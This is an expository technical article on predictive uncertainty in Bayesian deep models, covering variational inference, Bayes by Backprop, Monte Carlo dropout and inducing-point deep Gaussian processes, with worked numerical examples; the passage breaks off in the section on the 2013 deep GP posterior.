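# Predictive uncertainty in Bayesian deep models: layered variational posteriors and Monte Carlo sampling

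## What does it mean for a layered model to report its uncertainty?

A Bayesian deep model is a model with several layers, most often a neural network, that keeps a probability distribution over the functions its layers compute. An ordinary network uses one function and returns one answer per input, while a Bayesian one averages over many functions and returns a distribution over answers. The centre of that distribution serves as the prediction and its width as the error bar. The two main families are Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes. Bayesian neural networks, which Neal studied in depth in 1995, put the distribution on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next. Deep Gaussian processes, which Damianou and Lawrence proposed in 2013, put it on the functions directly. Exact calculation is infeasible for both, so much of the literature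 concerns approximations and whether the error bars remain reliable under them.

### What a single fit leaves out

*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) gives the binding affinity of a new drug candidate as a typical quantity to predict. Suppose a chemist trains a network on a few hundred measured compounds, and it predicts 7.2 on a logarithmic scale for a new one. To decide whether the compound is worth making, the chemist needs to know whether the affinity is likely to be between 7.1 and 7.3 or could be anywhere from 5 to 9, and a single number doesn't give that range.

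The usual way to train the network is maximum likelihood, which picks the one setting of the weights under which the observed data are most probable. With Gaussian measurement noise this amounts to least squares, and the leftover scatter gives an estimate of the noise. Maximum likelihood ignores the many other settings of the weights that fit the same few hundred compounds about as well but disagree about the new one. Ober shows the problem on a toy regression with bump-shaped features of a single input. With too few bumps the fit misses the shape of the data, and with too many it fits the noise and predicts extreme values outside the range of the data. The training error doesn't reveal the overfitting, because the overfitted model has the lowest training error.

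Training the network to output a variance with each prediction does not give a reliable measure of uncertainty for an unfamiliar compound. The variance is also a fitted function, so it is extrapolated just as the prediction is.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior, prediction

The Bayesian remedy is to keep every setting of the weights in play and weight each by its plausibility. Write θ for the unknowns and D for the data. The prior p(θ) is a distribution over the unknowns before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability of the data under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after seeing the data:

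p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ.

The denominator p(D) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is low when a model fits badly or when the prior spreads probability thinly over functions that the data rule out, so it can help choose between models. In Ober's toy problem, it is highest for the model with an intermediate number of bumps.

Predictions come from averaging over the posterior. For a new input x* the predictive distribution over the output y* is

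p(y*|x*,D) = ∫ p(y*|x*,θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

This integral has an exact answer when the output is a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The posterior over the weights is then Gaussian, with mean m and covariance Σ, and the prediction at x* is Gaussian with mean mᵀφ(x*) and variance φ(x*)ᵀ Σ φ(x*) + σ².

A model with one weight, y = wx + noise, shows what the first variance term does. If the prior variance of w and the noise variance are both 1, and nine measurements are all made at x = 1, the posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The predictive variance is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 at x* = 1 and 25 × 0.1 + 1 = 3.5 at x* = 5. A maximum likelihood fit with the same known noise variance would give a variance of 1 at both points.

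### Why deep models have no exact answer

The linear case can be solved exactly because the output is linear in the weights, so the likelihood is Gaussian in the weights as well. A single nonlinearity between two layers removes this property. For example, the posterior for the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ tanh(w₁x) contains the exponential of a squared error with a tanh inside it, and its integral has no closed form. Flipping the sign of both weights also leaves the function unchanged, so a peak at (w₁, w₂) implies an equal peak at (−w₁, −w₂).

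Larger networks have more of these equivalent peaks. Reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weights without changing the function, so, as Ober points out, a layer of ν units contributes ν! equivalent peaks. For 50 units that is about 3 × 10⁶⁴. A brute-force grid is also impractical, since ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network of a hundred weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) identifies the evidence as the main obstacle, which requires an integral over all the weights at once.

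What remains possible is to average over a finite number of draws. Given S samples θ¹, …, θˢ from the posterior, *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) writes the standard estimate as

p(y*|x*,D) ≈ (1/S) [p(y*|x*,θ¹) + … + p(y*|x*,θˢ)].

In regression with Gaussian noise, each term in the average is a Gaussian density, so the average is a Gaussian mixture. The mixture can be lopsided or have several peaks, even though each component is symmetric and has only one.

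The difficulty is then getting the samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and simulates a frictionless particle rolling over it, giving the particle a new random push at intervals. In the long run, the particle's positions at the end of each interval are draws from the exact posterior. Many researchers use HMC as the reference for other methods, but Ober notes that each sample takes several passes over the entire dataset and that it is very hard to tell when the chain has run long enough.

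Variational inference is cheaper. It replaces the posterior p with a simpler distribution q, the variational posterior, and adjusts q until the two are close. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) log [q(θ)/p(θ|D)] dθ,

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In this direction the penalty is heavy where q puts probability and p has almost none, and light where q ignores a region that p covers. Since p is the very thing nobody can compute, practitioners minimise the divergence indirectly, by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence.

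A third option, the deep ensemble, comes from outside Bayesian theory. It consists of several copies of a network, each trained separately from its own random starting point, and their predictions are averaged as if the networks were posterior samples. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* describes ensembles as a strong and robust baseline, but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

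### From networks to Gaussian processes and back

A fully connected network transforms its input one layer at a time. If X is the matrix of inputs, with one row per data point, and Wˡ is the matrix of weights in layer l, the first layer computes F¹ = XW¹. Each later layer computes Fˡ = φ(Fˡ⁻¹)Wˡ, where φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A Bayesian network keeps this architecture but places a prior on the weights, usually a zero-mean Gaussian that treats layers as independent, and the goal is to find the posterior over the weights given the data.

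A Gaussian process drops the weights and puts the prior on the function itself. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, often zero, and a covariance function, or kernel, k(x,x′) define it completely. The kernel fixes how strongly the outputs at two inputs go together. A popular choice is the squared exponential,

k(x,x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

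under which nearby inputs have similar outputs and the length ℓ sets what counts as near.

With Gaussian noise, the posterior has a closed form. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all training inputs and k* the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and x*. The function value at x* then has mean k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*. The first term of the variance is its prior value, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Far from all the data, k* shrinks to zero and the variance returns to its prior value, as the chemist wanted for an unfamiliar compound. The computation needed for the matrix inverse grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data requires a thousand times the computation.

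The other limitation is the kernel. The squared exponential can adjust how smooth the function is and little else, whereas the strength of deep networks is that their early layers learn useful features. A deep Gaussian process tries to have both by stacking. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, define it recursively: set F⁰ = X, and let

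Fˡ = fˡ(Fˡ⁻¹),

where each fˡ is a Gaussian process whose inputs are the outputs of the one before. Some versions add a little noise between layers, as *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) does explicitly; Salimbeni and Deisenroth fold that noise into the kernel.

Despite its name, a deep Gaussian process is generally not a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty-Aware Neural Multivariate Geostatistics* (2026) states that each layer is normal only given the layer beneath. With two inputs and two layers that use squared exponential kernels, the correlation between the final outputs depends on how far apart the first layer places the inputs, and that distance is random. Averaging over it mixes Gaussians with different correlations, and such a mixture is not Gaussian. The posterior therefore loses its closed form, so deep Gaussian processes need approximation, as neural networks do. The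 usual methods summarise each layer by a small set of inducing points.

The two families are closer than their descriptions suggest. Take one unit in layer l of a Bayesian neural network and hold the previous layer's values F fixed. The unit's outputs at all the data points form the vector f = φ(F)w, where w is that unit's column of weights. Let the prior on w be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S/N, where N is the width of the previous layer. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is again Gaussian, so f is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

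K(F) = φ(F) S φ(F)ᵀ / N.

That is, by definition, a Gaussian process layer with a particular kernel. The same step applies to every layer, with X replacing φ(F) in the first, so a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors is a deep Gaussian process. Ober and Aitchison (2021), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, call this a "remarkable but underappreciated fact" and use it to build a single approximation for both models.

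The network's kernel is an inner product of N features, so its covariance matrix has rank at most N however many data points there are. Ober suspects that this degeneracy is why few people have used the connection. If the earlier layers are fixed, 50 independent noiseless observations fully determine a layer with 50 features, and its uncertainty drops to zero everywhere, even far from any data. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so no finite number of observations can do this.

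### Noise and ignorance

The two terms in the linear model's variance formula represent different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is scatter in the outcomes themselves, such as measurement error in the affinity assay. More data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is uncertainty about which function is right, and it should shrink as data accumulate.

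For any model that averages over samples, the total predictive variance is likewise the average of the samples' noise variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose three networks from the posterior predict 6.6, 7.2 and 7.8 for the new compound, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The average noise variance is 0.25, and the variance of the means is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.24. The total variance is 0.49, so the standard deviation is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a single network. The chemist can also see that about half the variance comes from differences between the networks' predictions, which further experiments on similar compounds might reduce.

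For classifiers, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown function. Two extreme cases give the same 50–50 averaged prediction. If every sampled network puts probability 0.5 on "binds", all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas if half of them put 1 on "binds" and half put 0, all of it is epistemic.

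*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses an example similar to the second case to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty in use contradict each other. Only two candidates survive, and they disagree as much as possible, so epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement but nearly zero if measured by the number of surviving candidates.

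More data might not decide between the two either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden binary variable fixes the outcome and data from the deployment distribution contain no information about it. Anyone who knew the variable could predict the outcome perfectly, so the uncertainty is not noise. Yet no amount of such data reduces it, while a single observation of a different type removes it. A chemist whose assay never registers some property of the compounds could be in that position.

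The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. Adding a new measured feature to the inputs can turn noise into something predictable, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance, so the two labels have a clear meaning only within a given model. The variance and entropy formulas are still exact, but they separate noise as the model represents it from disagreement among the functions the model allows. If every candidate function is wrong in the same way, the disagreement term will not reflect the error.

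### Checking an error bar

Ordinary test data can be used to check the whole predictive distribution, but not to observe the two parts separately. The basic requirement is calibration, meaning that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies.

For regression, the most direct check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. Suppose the affinity model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it predicts 0.5. Its nominal 95% intervals then extend only 0.98 either side of each prediction and contain about 67% of the outcomes, even if its predictions are the most accurate available. Good coverage alone is not enough, because a model that ignores its input can reach exactly 95% by giving every compound the same wide interval. An average of 95% can also hide intervals that are too narrow for one kind of compound and too wide for another.

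The usual measure for classifiers is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence (the probability assigned to the predicted class), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Ober, citing work from 2017, describes overconfidence as the typical failure of networks trained by maximum likelihood, with class probabilities often well above the accuracy.

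Test log-likelihood applies to both kinds of task. It is the average of log p(y|x,D) over held-out outcomes, so it is higher when the model assigns more probability to the outcomes that occur. Its negative is the NLL. Three imaginary classifiers, each predicting whether each of 1,000 compounds binds, show how log-likelihood differs from ECE. Each classifier has a single confidence level for all its predictions, and its error rate is the same for "binds" and "does not bind" predictions.

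| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| B | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | −0.33 |
| C | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | −0.67 |

Model A is accurate but badly calibrated. It makes one error in ten, while its confidence implies one in a hundred, and this is the only reason it has a lower log-likelihood than B. Model C is perfectly calibrated, so it beats A on ECE, but it has the worst log-likelihood of the three because it is so often wrong.

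The reason is that the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) sets out this decomposition, which goes back to 2009 and holds for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The calibration error is the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the stated probabilities, and the refinement error is the loss that would remain after correcting every stated probability to its observed frequency. The sum is 0.14 + 0.33 for A, 0 + 0.33 for B, and 0 + 0.67 for C. When one model has a better test log-likelihood than another, the total alone doesn't show whether the gain comes from better calibration or better predictions.

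*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits refinement error into the uncertainty that the inputs cannot remove and the information lost when a model compresses an input into a score. Suppose C gives "binds" a probability of 0.6 for every compound in a group where half the compounds bind 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The group average is exactly 0.6, so calibration checks based on the scores alone would find no error, although the probability is wrong for every compound. About 0.2 of C's refinement error of 0.67 would come from giving both halves the same score.

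In regression, log-likelihood is a log density, so its value depends on the units of the outcome and can be positive. Comparisons make sense only on the same data at the same scale. Log-likelihood is also sensitive to rare surprises. With a Gaussian prediction, an outcome six predicted standard deviations from the mean has a log-likelihood 18 units lower than an outcome at the mean, which lowers the average over a hundred test points by 0.18. In a measure of coverage, the same outcome counts as only one miss in a hundred.

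## How is a distribution over network weights fitted by maximising a lower bound?

The lower bound comes from applying Bayes' rule to the divergence from q to the posterior. Write E_q for the average over draws of θ from q. The divergence is

KL(q‖p(θ|D)) = E_q[log q(θ)] − E_q[log p(θ|D)],

and Bayes' rule gives log p(θ|D) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D). The evidence p(D) does not depend on θ, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Substituting and rearranging gives

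log p(D) = E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q‖p(θ)) + KL(q‖p(θ|D)).

The first two terms on the right are the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. They contain only q, the likelihood and the prior, all of which are known. The last term is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the log evidence. Because the log evidence does not depend on q, maximising the bound also minimises the divergence from q to the posterior, as Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*.

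The expected log-likelihood measures fit, and is high when most of the functions drawn from q explain the data well. The KL divergence penalises q for moving away from the prior. Without the penalty, q would shrink to a spike on the maximum likelihood weights, and without the fit term it would stay at the prior. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, recalls Zellner's 1988 result that the best q among all distributions is the exact posterior. Any error in variational inference therefore comes from restricting q to a convenient family, or from an optimiser that fails to find the best member of that family.

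Hinton and van Camp, who first proposed fitting networks this way in 1993, interpreted the two terms through data compression. A sender conveys the training outcomes to someone who already has the inputs by transmitting the weights, then the errors that the network makes with them. The KL term is the length of the message for the weights, and the fit term is the length of the message for the errors. A network that memorises its data needs a long message for its weights.

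### One weight, worked through

Suppose a model has a single weight w with prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe y = w + noise once, where the noise is also N(0, 1), and get y = 2. The evidence and posterior can both be computed exactly. Under the prior, y has distribution N(0, 2), so the log evidence is −½ log(4π) − 1 = −2.266. The posterior is N(1, 0.5), with its mean halfway between the prior mean and the observation.

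For a Gaussian q = N(μ, σ²) and a prior N(0, s²), the penalty has a closed form:

KL(q‖p) = ½ [(μ² + σ²)/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²)].

The expected log-likelihood is −½ log(2π) − ½[(2 − μ)² + σ²]. Three choices of q give these values:

| q | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | Bound | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the prior | −3.419 | 0 | −3.419 | 1.153 |
| N(2, 0.01), close to maximum likelihood | −0.924 | 3.808 | −4.732 | 2.466 |
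| N(1, 0.5), the posterior | −1.669 | 0.597 | −2.266 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to −2.266. The narrow q around w = 2 has the best fit but the worst bound, because it is far from the prior and too narrow for a single noisy measurement. The derivative of the bound with respect to μ is 2 − 2μ, and with respect to σ² it is 1/(2σ²) − 1. Setting both to zero gives μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, so maximising the bound recovers the exact posterior.

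### Fitting a network

A general Gaussian over a network's weights is impractical because the full covariance matrix for a million weights has about half a trillion distinct entries. The usual choice is a mean-field posterior, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian N(μ, σ²). This independence assumption limits the uncertainty the network can represent. The expected log-likelihood has no closed form because the weights pass through nonlinear layers, so it has to be estimated by sampling.

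Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, introduced a sampling method that worked for most kinds of network, whereas earlier methods had handled only a few simple architectures. But its gradient estimates were biased. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the bias and called their method Bayes by Backprop.

The obstacle is that a random draw has no derivative. If a program draws w from N(μ, σ²) and computes a loss, nothing connects the loss to μ and σ. Reparameterisation supplies the connection. It draws ε from N(0, 1), which involves no parameters, and sets

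w = μ + σε.

This w has the required distribution and is a differentiable function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε. The average of the resulting gradients over many draws of ε approaches the true gradient of the bound.

One training step, for a dataset of N points and a Gaussian prior N(0, s²) on each weight, then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random minibatch of M data points.
2. Draw a separate ε for every weight.
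3. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
4. Run the network on the minibatch, add up −log p(y|x,w) over its points, and multiply the sum by N/M.
5. Add the closed-form KL term, summed over all weights.
6. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the derivative of the loss in step 4 with respect to each weight. The derivative of the whole objective is g + μ/s² for the mean and gε + σ/s² − 1/σ for the standard deviation.
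7. Move each μ and σ a small step against its derivative.

Blundell and colleagues point out that standard training already computes the gradient g, so learning σ as well as μ only requires rescaling and shifting g. To keep σ positive, they store a number ρ for each weight and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

A single step on the one-weight model shows how noisy the gradient estimate is. If μ = 0, σ = 1 and the draw is ε = 0.5, then w = 0.5 and g = −(2 − 0.5) = −1.5. The estimated derivatives are −1.5 for μ and −0.75 for σ, so the step raises both. The true derivatives are −2 and +1, so σ should have been lowered. A second draw of ε = −1 would give −3 and +3, and the averages over the two draws, −2.25 and +1.125, are close to the true values.

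The derivative for σ also shows what sets the final width of each weight's distribution. Averaged over ε, the term gε equals σ times the average curvature of the loss in that weight. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

1/σ² = 1/s² + curvature.

If the loss hardly depends on a weight, it has almost no curvature in that weight, and the weight's variational posterior stays about as wide as the prior. The posterior is narrow for weights that the data constrain tightly. In the one-weight model, the curvature and 1/s² are both 1, so σ² is again 0.5.

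With 60,000 data points and minibatches of 100, leaving out the factor N/M in step 4 would give the KL term 600 times its proper weight. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent convention, averaging the loss over the minibatch and dividing the KL term by N. Blundell and colleagues instead split the KL term unevenly across the minibatches in each pass through the data, with about half on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on. The total is the same, but the prior has most influence early in the pass and the data later.

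Their preferred prior was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, so that most weights are expected to be tiny and a few large. With this prior, the KL term has no closed form, so they estimated it as log q(w) − log p(w) from the same sampled weights. When a closed form did exist, sampling performed neither better nor worse than using it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still teaches the method with this prior, with default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5.

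The bound stands in for the log evidence, so maximising it is also a way to choose the prior's parameters, but Blundell and colleagues got worse results this way and used cross-validation instead. The prior has far fewer parameters than the posterior, so it adapted first, to the poor weights at the start of training, and then held the posterior near them.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method was about as accurate as dropout, then the usual way to reduce overfitting. It needs twice as many parameters as an ordinary network. Özdemir and colleagues note that using several weight samples per step multiplies memory use by the number of samples, and they consider this a main reason why such networks have mostly been limited to small demonstrations. They address it by giving each processor the same minibatch and a share of the weight samples.

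### Sampling outputs instead of weights

In the procedure above, all the points in a minibatch share one draw of the weights. An unlucky draw therefore affects every point in the same way, and a larger minibatch does not average it out. Kingma and colleagues express this as a formula. If Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of one point under the sampled weights, the variance of the estimated fit term is

N² [Var(Lᵢ)/M + (M − 1)/M × Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)].

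Only the first part shrinks as M grows. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance 0.1. Then the bracket is 0.109 for a minibatch of 100 and 0.101 for one of 1,000, so ten times the computation reduces the estimate's variance by only about 7%.

Drawing separate weights for every data point would make the covariance zero, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a minibatch of M points would need M million random numbers. Kingma and colleagues observed that the weights affect the loss only through the layer's outputs, of which there are a thousand per point. An output is a weighted sum b = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where the a's are the layer's inputs. When the weights are independent Gaussians and the inputs are fixed, b is Gaussian too, with

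mean a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + … and variance a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + ….

For inputs of 1 and 2, weight means of 0.5 and 0.25, and weight standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the output b has mean 1 and variance 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The program can draw b directly from this distribution instead of drawing the weights, which is called the local reparameterisation trick. The trick leaves the bound unchanged because the fit term is a sum of averages, one per data point, and each depends only on the distribution of that point's outputs.

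The trick reduces variance in a second way. The gradient estimate for a weight's σ relies on the correlation between that weight's noise and the error signal from the loss. When the program samples weights, a thousand separate noise values feed into each output, so each has only a faint effect, whereas only one feeds into each output when the program samples outputs directly.

Kingma and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST, with a network of three hidden layers and minibatches of 1,000. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimates after 10 and 100 passes through the data (epochs).

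| Estimator | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One weight draw per data point | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Sampled outputs | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Drawing separate weights for each data point reduces the variance most early in training, and sampling outputs instead roughly halves it again throughout training. Sampling outputs was also far faster, taking 7.4 seconds per epoch compared with 1,635 for separate weight draws. The last row shows the variance from the choice of minibatch alone. Late in training, the best estimator's variance in the top layer is still about 20 times higher than this, so the weight noise remains the main source of variance.

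### Dropout as a variational posterior

Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each training step. Users normally switch it off to make predictions. A variant multiplies each unit by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α = r/(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate. Kingma and colleagues showed that this variant is close to the procedure they had just described. Multiplying a unit by this noise, and ignoring the correlations it creates among the outputs that the unit feeds, amounts to giving each weight the distribution N(θ, αθ²), a mean-field posterior whose standard deviation is a fixed multiple of its mean. They then learned α during training and called the result variational dropout.

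Ordinary dropout training maximises a lower bound only if the KL term does not depend on θ, because the training loss contains no such term. Only one prior achieves this, with a density proportional to 1/|w|. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proved that under this prior neither the posterior nor the evidence that the objective should bound exists for standard networks. The area under 1/|w| is infinite near zero, and it stays infinite after multiplication by any likelihood that is continuous and positive there, as it is for these networks. They suggest treating the objective as maximum likelihood with a penalty, which could still work well in practice.

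Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, take the variational posterior q to be the distribution over weights that dropout produces. Let M be a layer's matrix of trained weights, with one row for each unit of the layer before. The random weight matrix is W = diag(z)M, where each entry of z is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise, so dropping a unit sets a whole row of W to zero. The fit term, estimated with one random draw of z per data point, is the usual dropout loss. With a prior N(0, 1/l²) on the weights, they approximate the KL term by (1 − r)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, which is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits a variational posterior.

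To predict, one leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network T times and averages the results. The method is called Monte Carlo dropout. In regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the T outputs plus a noise variance of

2Nλ / ((1 − r)l²),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With the chemist's few hundred compounds, say N = 500, and with r = 0.1 and l = 1, a weight decay of 0.001 implies a noise variance of 1.11, and a weight decay of 0.0001 implies 0.11. A setting that most people tune for accuracy thus also fixes the width of the error bars, unless l changes to compensate.

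The method needs no extra parameters or changes to training. Gal and Ghahramani reported considerably better test log-likelihoods than earlier approximate methods, including Graves's. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) has since applied the same idea to a technique that drops whole blocks of layers instead of single units.

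### Why the dropout objective is not a lower bound

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the dropout objective is not strictly an ELBO, citing Hron and colleagues for the reason. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each pattern of dropped units, and a Gaussian prior gives any finite set of points zero probability. The KL divergence from q to the prior is therefore infinite (or undefined, depending on the convention), so there is no finite bound to maximise.

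Gal and Ghahramani were aware of this and replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian, with a standard deviation around 10⁻³³, too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. The KL term is then finite but very large, because the closed form above contributes about 76 for every weight. For a network of a million weights, the bound would be some 76 million below the log evidence. This part of the KL term is the same for every M, so dropping it does not change which M is best. The remaining expression is a usable training loss, but it is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence.

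Hron and colleagues showed that letting the width go to zero and subtracting the infinite constant leaves an objective that looks like the ELBO, except that its KL term compares probabilities under q with densities under the prior. In the one-weight model, this objective can exceed the log evidence. With the prior narrowed to N(0, 0.01), y still equal to 2, and all of q on w = 0, the log-likelihood is −2.92 and the log prior density at zero is +1.38. The objective is therefore −1.54, while the log evidence is −2.90. Narrowing the prior further raises the objective without limit but barely changes the log evidence, so choosing the prior by maximising this objective would produce one that forces every weight to zero. Hron and colleagues suggest that the lack of a valid bound may explain why users of Monte Carlo dropout have to tune these settings on validation data.

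Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) also object to the shape of q in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, where they call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights and a known exact posterior. Dropout's q for this model consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, none of which was the true setting of the weights, so q gave the true setting probability zero. An independent Gaussian on each weight gave it a positive density and came within a KL divergence of 3.2 of the exact posterior. Dropout's q also has many separate peaks even when the posterior has only one, because the positions of the peaks depend on which weights are zeroed, not on the data.

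The same problem appears in the error bars of the one-weight model with its original N(0, 1) prior. For one observation of 2, the dropout objective is highest at M = 1 whatever the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, q puts probability 0.9 on w = 1 and 0.1 on w = 0, which gives a variance of 0.09, against an exact posterior variance of 0.5. With 100 observations averaging 2, the best M is 1.98, and the variance under dropout rises to 0.35 while the exact posterior variance falls to 0.01. A large network can more easily avoid becoming less certain with more data, because training can spread the computation across units so that losing any one of them changes the output little. But nothing in the dropout objective ties the spread of q to the amount of data, as the true KL term does.

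The dropout rate then has to be set another way, often by tuning for accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search over dropout rates and weight decay for a network that classifies spectra. Accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the search selected 12.5%. The same rate determines how much the network's repeated predictions differ, so choosing it for accuracy also set the stated uncertainty.

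## How does the same bound work for a deep Gaussian process?

The unknowns in a deep Gaussian process are whole functions, so to compute the lower bound we need a variational posterior over functions with finitely many parameters. The usual solution is to describe each layer by its values at a small number of inputs.

### One layer and its inducing points

Take a single Gaussian process f with N training inputs. Choose M further inputs Z, with M much smaller than N, and write u for the values of f at Z. These inputs and values are the inducing points. If u were known, the formulas for a Gaussian process with noiseless observations would give the distribution of f everywhere else, p(f|u). Since u is unknown, it gets a Gaussian variational posterior, q(u) = N(m, S), with a vector m of M means and an M × M covariance matrix S. The variational posterior for all the function values is then

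q(f, u) = p(f|u) q(u).

Anything the layer learns from the data has to pass through u. Given u, the rest of the function follows the prior.

Both factors are Gaussian, so the average over u has an exact form. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the inducing inputs, and let a(x) = K⁻¹k(Z, x), a vector that gives the influence of each inducing value at x. With a prior mean of zero, the formulas in Salimbeni and Deisenroth for the mean and variance of f(x) reduce to

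μ(x) = a(x)ᵀm,
v(x) = k(x,x) − a(x)ᵀ(K − S)a(x).

If S is zero, the layer treats u as noiseless measurements. If m is zero and S equals K, the layer goes back to its prior everywhere.

Suppose a layer has a squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1 and one inducing point at z = 0, with m = 1 and S = 0.1. At x = 0 the function value has mean 1 and variance 0.1. At x = 1, where a(x) = 0.61, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.67. At x = 3 the mean is 0.01 and the variance rounds to its prior value of 1.00.

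The lower bound simplifies because the prior and the variational posterior share the factor p(f|u), which cancels inside the logarithm. That leaves

bound = Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ|f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u)‖p(u)).

The term for data point i needs only μ(xᵢ) and v(xᵢ), so a program can estimate the sum from a minibatch. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence proposed this form in 2013. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expectation has a closed form,

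E[log p(y|f(x))] = log N(y; μ(x), σ²) − v(x)/(2σ²),

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density at y. The second term is a charge for being unsure of the function. The KL term also has a closed form:

½ [log|K| − log|S| − M + trace(K⁻¹S) + mᵀK⁻¹m].

For M = 1 it reduces to the formula for a single weight.

Using M inducing points reduces the computation for N data points from the order of N³ to NM². With N = 10,000 and M = 100, the count falls from about 10¹² operations to 10⁸. The inducing inputs Z are parameters of q, like m and S, so the optimiser can move them to where they raise the bound most. Meng and Zhang (2024), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, observe that the inducing inputs often end up where the function changes fastest, so a complicated function needs many of them.

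### The 2013 posterior

In a second layer, the kernel takes random inputs, so the exact averages above no longer apply.

In *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2012 preprint, published in 2013), Damianou and Lawrence kept the calculation exact by simplifying the posterior. In their model, the second layer receives x = f + noise, where f is the first layer's output. They gave the values of x at the data points a Gaussian variational posterior that is independent of f. The second layer then has Gaussian inputs, and the average of a squared exponential kernel over a Gaussian input has a closed form, so the whole bound can be computed without sampling.

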